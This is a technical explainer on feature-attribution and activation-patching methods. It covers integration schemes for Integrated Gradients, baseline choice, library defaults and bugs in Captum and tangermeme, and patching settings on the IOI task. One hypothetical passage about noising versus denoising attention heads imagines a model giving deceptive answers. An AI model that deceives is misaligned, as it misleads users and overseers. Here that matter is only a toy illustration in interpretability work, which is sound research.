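The schemes differ only in where they take the gradient and how they weight it. The left, right and midpoint schemes divide the line into $m$ equal steps, take the gradient at the start, end or middle of each step, and give each gradient a weight of $1/m$. The trapezoidal rule averages the left and right results. Gauss–Legendre quadrature uses unevenly spaced points and unequal weights, chosen so that $m$ points integrate any polynomial of degree up to $2m-1$ exactly. For the cube in the first section, two Gauss–Legendre points, at about 0.211 and 0.789, give the exact score.

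Researchers disagree on which scheme for approximating the integral is standard. Sundararajan and colleagues' published formula uses a right Riemann sum, while *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes the left sum as the current standard.

*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error of the left sum. If $g(\alpha)$ is the gradient at position $\alpha$, the error is at most about

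$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |g'(\alpha_k)|\,(\alpha_{k+1}-\alpha_k)^2$$

With equal steps, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, so doubling the number of steps halves it. The paper's algorithm chooses positions that minimize the bound, so steps are shorter where the gradient changes quickly.

The midpoint scheme is more accurate on smooth functions, where its error shrinks as $1/m^2$. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) tested this on a system of 10,000 agents, using a function whose exact attributions are known. The relative error fell from 0.4% with 5 points to 0.00011% with 300, matching the $1/m^2$ rate. The paper uses 30 points by default, which gives an error of about 0.01%.

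### A network with a kink

A ReLU network's gradient is constant along stretches of the line and jumps between them, so the good convergence rates for smooth functions no longer apply. The toy network from the first section, $g(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, has one such jump at $x = 1$, where its gradient drops from 1 to 0.

For the input $x = 2$ and a baseline of 0, the exact score is 1. Five steps with right endpoints sample the gradient at $x$ = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 0.8. Left endpoints sample the gradient at 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. The gradient is 1 at three of these points, so the score is 1.2.

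| Scheme, baseline 0 | Score (exact value 1) |
|---|---|
| Left endpoints, 5 steps | 1.2 |
| Right endpoints, 5 steps | 0.8 |
| Midpoints, 5 steps | 0.8 |
| Trapezoidal rule, 5 steps | 1.0 |
| Gauss–Legendre, 5 points | 0.716 |

Gauss–Legendre was exact for the cube but does worst here. Its middle point falls on the kink, where the gradient has no single value. The table follows the common software convention that the gradient of ReLU at zero is 0. If it were set to 1 instead, the midpoint score would be 1.2 and the Gauss–Legendre score 1.284. With an even number of points, both schemes would give exactly 1, since half the weight would fall on each side of the kink.

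Increasing $m$ shrinks the errors in the table but does not change the gap between this exact score and the exact score of 0 from a baseline of 1.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* computes IG exactly for piecewise-linear networks. Its algorithm finds every point on the line from the baseline to the input where the gradient jumps, then sums each constant gradient times the length of its segment. The paper used these exact values to count how many samples each approximation scheme needed to stay within 5%. It recommends the trapezoidal rule over the left sum, although in every model tested, the trapezoidal rule was less accurate than the left and right sums on some images.

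### What the libraries do by default

Most users never choose a scheme. Seldon's *IntegratedGradients* page documents the method in Alibi, a library for TensorFlow and Keras models that offers the same five schemes as Captum. According to its page, Xplique uses the trapezoidal rule rather than a left sum because the results are more accurate. innsight's *IntegratedGradient* page covers the R package from the earlier sections, and txv's *IntegratedGradients* page covers a small library for image transformers. The table also includes PyHealth, the medical library.

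| Library | Scheme | Steps | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Gauss–Legendre | 50 | 0 |
| Seldon's Alibi | Gauss–Legendre | 50 | `None` in the documented call |
| Xplique | Trapezoidal | 50 in the usage example | 0 in the usage example |
| PyHealth | Plain average over 51 points | 50 | "Unknown" token for codes, 0.01 for continuous measurements |
| innsight | Right endpoints | 50 | Reference input, `x_ref` |
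| txv | Riemann sum | 20 | 0 |

PnPXAI's *IntegratedGradients* page also gives 20 steps and a baseline of zero. Interpreto defaults to 10 interpolations, but its usage example sets 50, so a user who copies the example gets five times as many as one who keeps the default.

A baseline of zero can also mean different images in two projects that use the same library, depending on how the users prepared their data. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, zero is black. Many image pipelines subtract the average colour first, which makes zero a uniform image of that colour. Two papers could therefore both correctly report "Captum, default baseline" and have used different baseline images.

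### What the completeness check can detect

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, prove what the completeness check measures when $F$ has a continuous gradient. Write $\varphi(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the model's output along the line. By the chain rule, its slope is

$$\varphi'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}$$

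Adding up the estimated scores of all the features therefore gives $\sum_k w_k\,\varphi'(\alpha_k)$, which is the chosen scheme applied to $\varphi'$. The exact integral of $\varphi'$ is $F(x) - F(x')$. The convergence delta is the difference:

$$\delta = \sum_k w_k\,\varphi'(\alpha_k) - \int_0^1 \varphi'(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

The delta is thus exactly the error in integrating one function, the slope of the output along the line. The same is true for a ReLU network if the line crosses only finitely many kinks. In correct code, a delta larger than rounding error always means the integration is inaccurate.

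The convergence delta can be zero even when the scores are wrong. Because $\varphi'$ is a sum over features, the delta gives only the total of the scores' errors, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. Consider $h(x_1, x_2) = g(x_1) - g(x_2)$ at the input (2, 2), with a baseline of (0, 0). The exact scores are 1 and −1, but five right-endpoint steps give 0.8 and −0.8, so both are wrong by 20%. The delta is still zero, because the computed scores sum to 0 and the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input.

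Errors like these can change which feature ranks first. If a third input contributes $0.9x_3$ and is set to 1, every scheme gives it exactly 0.9 because its gradient is constant. The exact scores are then 1, −1 and 0.9, so $x_1$ ranks first. Five right-endpoint steps give 0.8, −0.8 and 0.9, which puts $x_3$ first even though the delta is still zero.

Trained networks do contain large contributions that cancel. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) split IG's total among the routes a signal can take through a network. In a small digit classifier, they looked at a hidden neuron that was highly active on images of a 3 but seemed to add little to the score for "3". They found strong positive and negative contributions across its 16,384 downstream routes that nearly cancelled. To check the integration, they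 measured the completeness error and also compared the individual route scores with a 512-step reference.

Most users have only the delta to judge accuracy by, and Captum describes it as a possible "proxy of correctness" for the approximation. The delta is one number per example, however many features there are. The example in Captum's usage guide names it `approximation_error`, which could wrongly suggest that it measures the error in each score. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which extends IG to causal paths between features, reports a delta for each sample in a test with 774 features. A small delta there is necessary for accurate scores but does not guarantee them, because errors in different features' scores can cancel when summed.

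### How many steps are enough

Systematic sweeps of attribution settings go back at least to Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, who used 1,735 photographs and four image classifiers. They mostly varied the settings of other methods, such as one that slides a grey or black patch across the image and records how the prediction changes. Changing the patch's width by one pixel barely altered the heat maps, but the score for locating the main object varied by about 10% of its average. Averaging accuracy over a whole dataset hid much of the change in individual explanations. They ran IG only from an all-zero image, so their results give little evidence about the effect of its baseline.

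Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, swept IG's step count on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used IG to find the words that mattered most to a model's answer, then asked the model to revise its own explanation in light of them. They tried nine step counts from 100 to 1,500 on 100 questions from each of three datasets. For Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, the convergence delta changed little beyond about 500 steps. Qwen2.5 converged more slowly and less steadily, so they used 1,000 steps for it. They suggest that architectural differences may be the reason but didn't test this.

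Five hundred steps is ten times the default in Captum and Alibi, so a researcher who ran Llama 3.1 with default settings might get noticeably inaccurate scores. Gauss–Legendre could need fewer points than a plain sum, though. The sweep also relied on the delta alone, and a flat delta doesn't show that more steps would no longer change which five words scored highest. Those five were the only words Wang and Atanasova passed to the model.

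Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, made a more direct comparison for a weather-forecasting network. They computed IG with $m$ steps and with $2m$ steps, then correlated the two sets of scores. This can reveal errors that cancel when the scores are summed, because it compares the scores feature by feature. They tested 50 randomly chosen predictions and 50 on which the model had done especially badly.

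Scores from four steps correlated well with those from eight, and the correlation stayed high at every later doubling. For the badly predicted cases, the four-step scores added up to a median of 96% of the change in output, but the gap sometimes exceeded the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues had suggested. Although Lucatelli and colleagues made four steps the default to keep their interactive tool fast, they advise eight for users with a graphics processor because of this gap.

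They then recomputed their main example, a forecast during Hurricane Laura in 2020, with 64 steps. The attributions now accounted for 99.99% of the change in output, compared with 99.42% for temperature and 98.8% for rainfall with four steps. Among the ten highest-ranked inputs for temperature, near-surface humidity and an earlier temperature reading swapped places. The swap mattered little here because their shares were small, but it would have affected any claim about which of the two the model relied on more.

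Comparing $m$ with $2m$ steps can also miss an error. With right endpoints, the toy network $g$ gets 0.8 from both five and ten steps, since one of the ten points lands on the kink and contributes nothing. The two runs agree, but both are wrong by 20%. Twenty steps give 0.9, so a third run would have exposed the problem. Correlation does not detect any error that scales all the scores equally.

The weather model needed four to eight steps and Llama needed about 500, so no single default can suit every network. The usual range of 20 to 300 would be more steps than the weather model needs and too few for Llama. The practical answer is to sweep the step count on the model being studied and watch how the scores or ranks that the conclusion depends on change.

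Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) avoided the problem in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* by removing all the bias terms from ReLU networks. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so the gradient is the same all along the line from zero to the input. IG with a zero baseline then equals the input times the gradient, with no integral to approximate, though this shortcut doesn't work for other baselines. They report that removing the bias terms had a surprisingly small effect on accuracy.

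Feng and colleagues instead built a graph network in which every operation is a polynomial. With four blocks, the gradient along the line has degree at most 15, so eight Gauss–Legendre points integrate it exactly. In their test, the completeness error dropped to the level of 32-bit rounding at eight points, as predicted. Accuracy stayed within a percentage point of a standard network's on five datasets. Neither approach helps explain an existing language model, which has biases and softmax functions.

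### How the baseline changes the answer

Any feature that equals the baseline gets an IG score of zero, because IG multiplies each feature's average gradient by its difference from the baseline. Seldon's image tutorial warns that black areas always get zero attribution with a black baseline. Even if a classifier recognized a black cat by its fur, the perfectly black pixels would score zero. With a white baseline, white areas would score zero instead.

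The baseline can also reverse a ranking. Let $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ and the input be (1, 3), an example that Sundararajan and colleagues use for another purpose. From a baseline of (0, 0), $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the line to the input, so it gets the full score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. From a baseline of (1, 0), $x_1$ never changes, so $x_2$ gets the full score. Both calculations are exact and satisfy completeness.

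Sundararajan and colleagues say that a good baseline should give a model output near zero and contain no signal. A near-zero output isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. Attributions measured from that picture might then reflect the alterations. A black image and an image of random noise both seem to meet the two criteria. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer black partly because it may give cleaner pictures of edges, but that isn't evidence that the heat map is more accurate.

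Modern image models don't always pass the first test. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) fed an all-black image to DETR, a network that draws boxes around objects and labels them, and it still produced boxes and class scores. The attributions for a real photograph therefore explain how DETR's output differs from its output for a black image, not the whole output. Cui and Fan accept this. They argue that finding an input that produces a chosen output is nearly impossible, so researchers should fix the input baseline at zero and compare against the resulting output.

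Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues replaced each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, with zeros. They acknowledge that this isn't a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, which makes zero a natural limit. In their translation model, they zeroed the embeddings of all tokens except the start and end markers. Wang and Atanasova used the embedding of the end-of-text token, which they consider neutral. However, that token is a real input with a learned meaning, and a model may respond strongly to it.

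Neither choice for text is based on a comparison. Wang and Atanasova varied the number of steps, the number of important words and the settings of a competing method, but kept the same baseline throughout. There is therefore much less evidence on text baselines than on step counts, even though a bad baseline can do more damage than a bad step count.

In the weather study, Lucatelli and colleagues gave the scores a clear meaning by using the long-term average of each weather variable as the baseline. A positive score means that the feature pushed the forecast above what the model would predict from average conditions. A forecaster can understand that comparison. A baseline of zero pressure and a temperature of absolute zero would be a useless reference.

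### Different questions, or no answer at all?

Cui and Fan argue that an interpretation without a baseline is meaningless, and compare the baseline to the ground against which people measure a car's speed. This is compatible with Sarpong and Commey's view that different baselines answer different questions, since readers can tell which question a reported result answers only if the report states the baseline.

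If a report shows a heat map without naming the baseline, a reader can't tell whether a region that scores zero is one the model ignores or one that matches the baseline. A reader who has the model can subtract the total of the scores from $F(x)$ to recover the output at the baseline, but many inputs share that output, so it doesn't identify the baseline. The heat map is still not quite meaningless, because if the report names the library, its version and the way it scaled the inputs, a reader can often look up the default baseline and rerun the calculation.

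Cui and Fan are less convincing when they defend the all-zero image as the proper baseline. Their main argument is that pixel values count up from zero, so an image's content is naturally its difference from black. This reflects how image files store pixels more than what a network has learned, and it gives no guidance for text or rescaled data. They also propose to judge explanations by attribution error, the gap between the attributions and the quantity they should explain. If that gap is a total over features, then, like the convergence delta, it can't show which baseline is better.

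Each baseline corresponds to a different question, but some are more useful than others. Someone who asks why a scan looks diseased probably wants a comparison with a healthy scan, not a black image. A claim that a model ignores a feature is broader because it mentions no comparison. A zero score from one baseline can't support it, since a black baseline gives a black cat's pixels zero scores even if the model relies on them. The researcher would need low scores from several baselines that differ from the input in that feature, with enough steps for each score to settle.

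## Side-by-side tests of software libraries

A researcher can state the baseline and step count and still report wrong scores because the library has a bug. To look for such bugs, the researcher can run two libraries on the same model, input and baseline, with matching options, and compare the scores feature by feature. If the scores differ by more than rounding error, the libraries define the method differently or one of them has a bug.

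Side-by-side tests need matching options to reveal faults in a library's code. Captum and Interpreto can give different integrated gradients scores because their default step counts differ, even if neither library has a fault. Testing with default settings is also useful because it measures how much two ordinary users' results would differ.

The developer of tangermeme, a library for analysing models of DNA, compared its implementation of DeepLIFT/SHAP with Captum's, using matched settings. The library's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* gives the code and output for each step. The developer had an interest in tangermeme performing better, but a reader with the model file could rerun the whole comparison.

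### How DeepLIFT replaces gradients

DeepLIFT compares an input with a reference, as IG does, but needs no integral. It runs the network on both and records what goes into and comes out of each non-linear layer. It then works backward from the output as an ordinary gradient calculation would, except that at each non-linear layer it replaces the gradient with a ratio:

$$m = \frac{\sigma(z) - \sigma(z')}{z - z'}$$

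Here $\sigma$ is the layer's function, and $z$ and $z'$ are the values it receives for the input and the reference. This is called the Rescale rule. Multiplying the result at the input by $x - x'$ gives the scores, which should add up to the change in the model's output. DeepLIFT/SHAP repeats the calculation for many references and averages the scores.

The toy network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ shows why the replacement matters. For an input of 2 and a reference of 0, the ReLU receives −1 and 1 and outputs 0 and 1. The ratio of its change in output to its change in input is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1), or ½. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the score is ½ times the distance of 2, or 1, which matches the change in the network's output. The ordinary gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, so without the replacement the score would be 0.

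The software therefore has to identify which layers are non-linear. Captum and tangermeme each keep a list of layer types with a rule for each. Linear layers don't have to be listed, because their ratio is the same as their gradient, and both libraries treat any unlisted layer type as linear. If a user writes a new non-linear layer and doesn't register it (add it to the list), the calculation still finishes but returns wrong scores.

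### The DNA-binding comparison

The test used BPNet, a convolutional network trained to predict where a protein called GATA2 binds to DNA. It takes a sequence of 2,114 DNA letters and has two outputs. The count output predicts the total binding signal as a single number. The profile output predicts how that signal is distributed along the DNA, with one value for each of 1,000 positions.

The developer put AGATAAG, a motif (a short pattern of letters) that GATA2 binds strongly, in the middle of a random sequence. To make references, the developer shuffled the sequence 20 times, keeping the frequencies of neighbouring letter pairs. Both libraries received the same 20 shuffles, so chance could not make their results differ.

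The two sets of scores matched on the count output. The convergence deltas were below 0.0000003 in both libraries, about as small as 32-bit arithmetic allows.

Captum had first reported deltas between −2.3 and −3.8 for these correct scores. The developer had set it to apply a standard correction for DNA, where one letter at a position always replaces another. Captum calculated the delta after the correction, when the scores no longer had to add up to the change in output. Captum's documentation warns that the delta isn't guaranteed when a user supplies a custom function. The developer also couldn't recalculate the deltas from Captum's final scores, because Captum had already averaged those scores over the references. The workaround was to pass in 20 copies of one reference.

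The profile output was harder to explain because DeepLIFT needs a single number. The developer added a custom layer that centred the 1,000 raw scores, multiplied each by its softmax probability and summed the results. Neither library had this layer on its list. The deltas in tangermeme now ranged from 0.66 to 1.40, and it printed a warning. Captum's scores looked the same on a plot, but it didn't warn that they might be wrong. It printed only its routine message about attaching hooks, the functions it uses to change the gradients.

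The developer's first attempt to register the layer crashed because the Rescale rule needs one output for each input, and the custom layer turned 1,000 numbers into one. The multiplication had to be in its own layer, separate from the final sum. Once the developer registered that smaller layer, tangermeme's deltas fell to the level of rounding error. Captum had no option for adding a layer, so the developer edited the list of layers in its code. Captum's deltas then also fell to near zero, and the two libraries' plots looked similar again.

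| Output | tangermeme | Captum |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Deltas below 0.0000003 | Same scores, deltas below 0.0000003 |
| Profile, layer not registered | Deltas of 0.66 to 1.40, with a warning | Scores look the same, large deltas, no warning |
| Profile, layer registered | Deltas near zero | Scores look similar, deltas near zero |

For the strong motif, the faulty and corrected plots highlighted the same letters, though the corrected scores were much lower. The developer then tried a weaker version of the motif, GATAA. The faulty scores still highlighted it, but it disappeared from the plot once the layer was registered. The corrected scores fit the model's predicted profile, which had clear peaks on either side of the strong motif and almost nothing around the weak one.

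A biologist looking at the faulty plot would have seen a known GATA2 motif in the right place and had little reason to doubt the plot. The developer warns that wrong scores can look plausible rather than noisy.

### Two libraries can agree and both be wrong

Comparing scores alone would not have caught the profile error, because the two libraries gave matching results before and after the fix. The libraries also aren't independent. According to tangermeme's *Tutorial A3*, its DeepLIFT/SHAP code is based on Captum's, and both treated an unlisted layer as linear. Agreement between libraries is stronger evidence when different people wrote each one from the published method, though they could still misread it in the same way.

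The convergence delta did catch the error. In IG, a large delta may only mean that the user took too few steps. DeepLIFT has no steps to increase, so a delta well above rounding error means the calculation is wrong. tangermeme's *deep lift shap* warns by default when the delta exceeds 0.001. In the developer's experience, an unregistered layer usually produces deltas above 0.01, while rounding rarely produces more than 0.001, even on a graphics card. These cutoffs assume outputs of ordinary size. If a model's predictions are around 0.00001, a delta of that size is a serious error.

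The comparison covers one model and one random sequence with two versions of a motif, and the developer judged several of the matches by eye. It proves that the failure can happen and can change a conclusion, but it doesn't show how often this occurs. The developer writes that missing warnings have "almost certainly" led users to calculate attributions incorrectly. That is plausible because custom layers are common, but the developer gives no count of affected studies.

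### Does Captum still fail this way?

Captum used to replace gradients only at modules, the named building blocks of a PyTorch network, so a calculation written as a plain function inside a layer got an ordinary gradient. The current source code also replaces gradients for a list of functions, including softmax and the multiplication of two quantities that both depend on the input. Those are the two non-linear steps in the custom layer from the test, so the example should now work without registration. This conclusion comes from reading the code, so the comparison would need to be rerun to confirm it.

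The general problem remains, because functions that aren't on the new list still get ordinary gradients. Take the cube $F(x) = x^3$ with an input of 1 and a reference of 0, where the correct score is 1. If the programmer writes `x * x * x`, the new code handles both multiplications and the score is 1. If the programmer writes `torch.pow(x, 3)`, the score is 3, because the new code handles `torch.pow` only when the exponent is 2 and otherwise uses the ordinary gradient at $x = 1$. The scores differ even though both programs compute the same function and the user runs the same method in the same version of the library.

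Captum would report a delta of 2 for the second program, but only if the user asked for it, and its DeepLIFT code doesn't warn about large deltas. Captum does raise an error for some other mistakes, such as using the same non-linear module twice in a network or giving DeepLIFT/SHAP a single reference. A user with an unlisted function gets a plausible set of scores and no error.

Captum's documentation is behind its code. The *FAQ* still says that DeepLIFT will not work properly with non-linear functions and that users must use modules. The *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* notes that the library replaces gradients for only a small set of non-linear operations. Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* offers release 0.9.0 for download, which piwheels' *captum* dates to 17 April 2026. The online source code has no version number, so the safest way to check whether an installed copy includes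 the change is to open its `deep_lift.py` file.

An upgrade can also introduce an error. A user reported in Captum's issue tracker that DeepLIFT's rule for max pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small region, broke between versions 0.5.0 and 0.6.0, both from 2022. The pooling code used to receive the gradient inside a one-item list and take the first item. After the upgrade, it received the gradient itself but still took the first item, which was the gradient for the first example in the batch, so other examples could have received that example's gradient. A change in how DeepLIFT attaches its hooks, described in the changelog reproduced by Safety CLI, probably caused the error. The current code uses the whole gradient.

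A convergence delta could easily miss this bug. In the current code, the pooling rule uses the affected gradient only where a value is the same for the input and the reference. Suppose such a value is $x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 0 in the reference and 1 in the input. With the correct gradient of 1, their scores are 1 and −1. With a wrong gradient of 0, both scores are 0. The scores sum to zero either way, so the delta doesn't change.

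Other packages use the name DeepLIFT for somewhat different calculations. Captum has only the Rescale rule. It lists a second rule, RevealCancel, as planned for a later release, so Captum can't be used to rerun a study that relied on RevealCancel. PyHealth's version replaces gradients only at activation functions that act on one number at a time and uses ordinary gradients elsewhere. The original DeepLIFT package's README, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, has separate entries comparing it with three other implementations.

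The libraries also use different default references. Captum's DeepLIFT uses zero, while tangermeme uses 20 shuffles of the input sequence. A zero reference isn't a possible DNA sequence, because every position must have a letter. If the user doesn't fix the random seed, tangermeme makes new shuffles each time and the scores change slightly. In a test with 1, 2, 5, 20 and 50 shuffles, the developer found that extra shuffles made less and less difference. With one shuffle, some letters inside a motif scored zero because the shuffled sequence happened to have the same letter there.

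### LRP packages and their defaults

Comparing LRP across packages takes more preparation because the name covers so many rules. The packages also use different frameworks, with Captum and Zennit working with PyTorch and innvestigate with TensorFlow. To compare all three, a researcher has to copy the network from one framework to the other and check that its outputs haven't changed. Otherwise, a difference in the scores could come from the copying.

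The closest LRP equivalent to the tangermeme comparison is the innsight developers' test from the first section, which also revealed the disagreement with innvestigate over bias terms. Because the test used small, untrained networks, it is good evidence about the arithmetic in each package but doesn't show how closely the packages agree on a large trained model. It also doesn't show what results users would get with default settings, because the developers adjusted the rules to match.

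Zennit users choose a composite, which assigns rules to layers. The example in Zennit's *Getting started* guide uses EpsilonGammaBox, which also needs a lower and an upper limit. The guide shows canonization as a separate option, so naming the package and the composite doesn't fully specify the calculation.

IRIS Laboratory's *PyTorch Implementation* describes a package that runs Zennit's code but chooses the LRP rule for the user. Its standard LRP tool applies the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0.000001$. In a ReLU network, that setting gives nearly the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient, which the package also offers as a separate tool. A user who ran both tools and saw them agree might wrongly treat the agreement as independent confirmation.

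The choice of rule can reverse a finding. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs and measured how much importance fell on a translucent watermark. With ordinary colour values, where larger numbers mean brighter pixels, both the epsilon rule and the alpha-beta rule gave the area more importance when the watermark was present. When they repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, the classifiers did about as well and the alpha-beta rule still gave the watermarked area more importance, but the epsilon rule gave it less. Two packages that default to different rules would therefore support opposite conclusions about the inverted images.

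Zennit has a problem similar to the one tangermeme's developer found in Captum. According to its guide, Zennit works only on models built strictly from PyTorch modules, including the activation functions. Writing a ReLU as a function instead of a module doesn't change what the network computes, but Zennit then has no module to attach a rule to.

### What could differ between patching libraries

All of these tests concern attribution, so they provide no evidence about whether libraries for activation patching agree. Researchers can patch a language model with TransformerLens, nnsight or their own PyTorch hooks. TransformerLens can rewrite a model's weights into a more convenient form when loading it, while the other two usually work on the weights as they are. The rewriting is meant to leave the model's predictions unchanged, but it changes some of the internal values that researchers patch.

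Weight folding is one such rewrite. Layer normalization rescales a set of activations, then multiplies each one by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Folding moves the scale and shift into the next layer's weights. Suppose the rescaled value is 2, the scale is 3, the shift is 1, and the next layer passes on its input unchanged. The original model stores an activation of 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. The folded model stores 2, but its next layer multiplies by 3 and adds 1, so both models output 7.

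Now suppose a researcher patches the stored activation, either with its value from another run, where the rescaled value was 0.5, or with zero:

| Intervention | Output of original model | Output of folded model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| Value from the other run | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Zero | 0 | 1 |

Patching with a value from another run, or with an average over many runs, gives the same result in the original and folded models, because folding changes the stored values of every run in the same way. Setting the activation to zero, however, removes the shift in the original model but not in the folded one, where the shift is part of the next layer. Two researchers who both report "we set the activation to zero" could therefore measure different effects without either having made a mistake.

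A second rewrite, centring, subtracts the average from everything a component writes. This doesn't change the predictions of models whose layer normalization would subtract the average anyway. If a component writes the values 4 and 2, the centred version writes 1 and −1. Setting both values to zero has the same effect on later layers in either version, but setting only the first to zero does not. The original version then has 0 and 2, which become −1 and 1 after the next layer subtracts the average, while the centred version has 0 and −1, which become 0.5 and −0.5. Some newer models use a form of normalization that doesn't subtract the average, so centring would change their predictions.

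Centring can also apply to the model's final scores, where it subtracts the average score of all words from each word's score. This changes some measures of a patch's effect. Suppose a patch lowers the correct answer's score from 5 to 3 and the average score from 2 to 1. Without centring, the correct answer's score drops by 2. With centring, it falls from 3 to 2, a drop of only 1. If the cutoff for "no effect" were 1.5, only the researcher who did not centre the scores would report that the component matters. The gap between two answers' scores and the probabilities would be the same with or without centring, because it subtracts the same amount from every word's score.

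Some tools add a start-of-sequence token before the prompt and others don't, so the model may receive different inputs for the same text. The extra token also shifts every word by one position. In "The capital of France is", counting from zero and treating each word as one token, "France" is at position 3. With a start token, position 3 is "of". A researcher who copied the position from a project without a start token would then patch the wrong word, and might conclude from the small effect that the component does nothing.

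Attention kernels, the low-level programs that compute attention, can make a patch fail silently. The faster ones never store the full table of attention weights, so the library has to switch to a slower kernel before a researcher can replace those weights. If it doesn't, and the researcher's hook is attached to a step that the fast kernel skips, the hook never runs. The model's output then stays the same, just as it would if the patched component had no effect.

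Activation patching has no convergence delta, but two checks can serve a similar purpose. In the first, the researcher replaces an activation with its own value, which should leave the output unchanged. A hook that never runs would also pass this check. In the second, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and replaces everything that one layer passes to the next, at every position, with the values from a clean prompt of the same length. The model should then give the clean output. If it still gives the corrupted output, the patch isn't working. This tests only the hook at that point, so a hook on a single attention head needs its own test, such as recording the head's value after the patch. Neither check would detect a position that is off by one, which is easiest to catch by printing the token at the patched position.

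## Experiments that vary the settings of activation patching

The result of activation patching depends on what the researcher replaces an activation with and how they score the change, even when the code replaces the right activation at the right word. Many experiments on these settings use the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The model reads a prompt such as "John and Mary went to the park, and John gave a ball to" and should continue with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced a circuit for this task by hand in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 144 attention heads.

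### Direction, corruption and unit

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Denoising copies a clean activation into a corrupted run to check whether the behaviour returns, while noising copies a corrupted activation into a clean run to check whether the behaviour breaks.

Noising and denoising can give different results for the same component. Suppose a model gives a deceptive answer only when heads A and B are both active. Noising either head stops the deception, but denoising one of them does nothing, because the other is still corrupted. Suppose instead that either head alone is enough. Denoising A restores the behaviour, but noising A does nothing, because B still supplies the signal. In that second case, a developer who noised one head at a time would report that neither head drives deceptive answers, although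 either can. Real models have such backups. In the IOI circuit, when researchers disable a head that supplies the name, another head partly takes over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups compensate for about 70% of the lost effect.

The corrupted prompt also determines what a patch can detect. In "John and Mary … John", the answer is Mary, who is named second. Changing the last word gives "John and Mary … Mary", where the answer is John, who is named first, so both the name and its position change. In "Mary and John … Mary", the answer is also John, but he is named second, so only the name changes. A head that tracks only the position of the answer can show an effect with the first corruption and none with the second.

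Researchers can also corrupt a run without a second prompt. They can replace an activation with zeros or with its average over many prompts, or add random noise to the embeddings of key words. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also lists optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant that harms the model's predictions least. Zeros and averages remove different information. If every prompt should be completed with a name, the average activation can still carry the information that a name comes next, while zeros remove it.

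The researcher must also choose whether to patch a component's whole output, which changes what every later component receives, or a single edge, which changes what only one later component receives. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six such choices, including which token positions to patch and whether to patch the circuit or everything outside it. It compares seven published studies, no two of which made all the same choices.

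### One patch with three scores

Researchers usually report the share of the behaviour that a patch recovers:

$$\text{share} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The metric $m$ is often the logit difference, which is the raw score (logit) of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. If it is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after the patch, the recovered share is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6, or 0.50.

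Another researcher might use the probability of the right answer, normalized over the two names. A logit difference of $d$ then gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-d})$.

| Metric | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | −2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Two-token probability | 0.982 | 0.119 | 0.731 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy on this prompt | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

Using probability as the metric also makes a patch's credit depend on the order of patching. Suppose a second patch raises the logit difference from 1 to 4, the same increase as the first patch produced. Measured by probability, the second patch gets a credit of only 0.29, because the first has already produced most of the increase in probability.

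Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because components add to the scores directly and the effect depends less on the starting point. But a patch that breaks the model might make both names equally likely, which moves the logit difference from −2 to 0. That counts as recovering a third of the behaviour, although the patch restored no information about the answer. They recommend computing several metrics and checking the score of each answer separately.

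### Random noise or a swapped word

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) is the first systematic study of these settings. It compares two corruptions. One adds strong random noise to the embeddings of key words, and the other replaces those words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

For IOI, they patched every attention head in GPT-2 small separately, averaged over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. They then checked which heads from the known circuit they had found:

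| Corruption and metric | Name movers (of 3) | Duplicate-token heads (of 2) | S-inhibition heads (of 4) | Negative name movers (of 2) | Induction heads (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, probability | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
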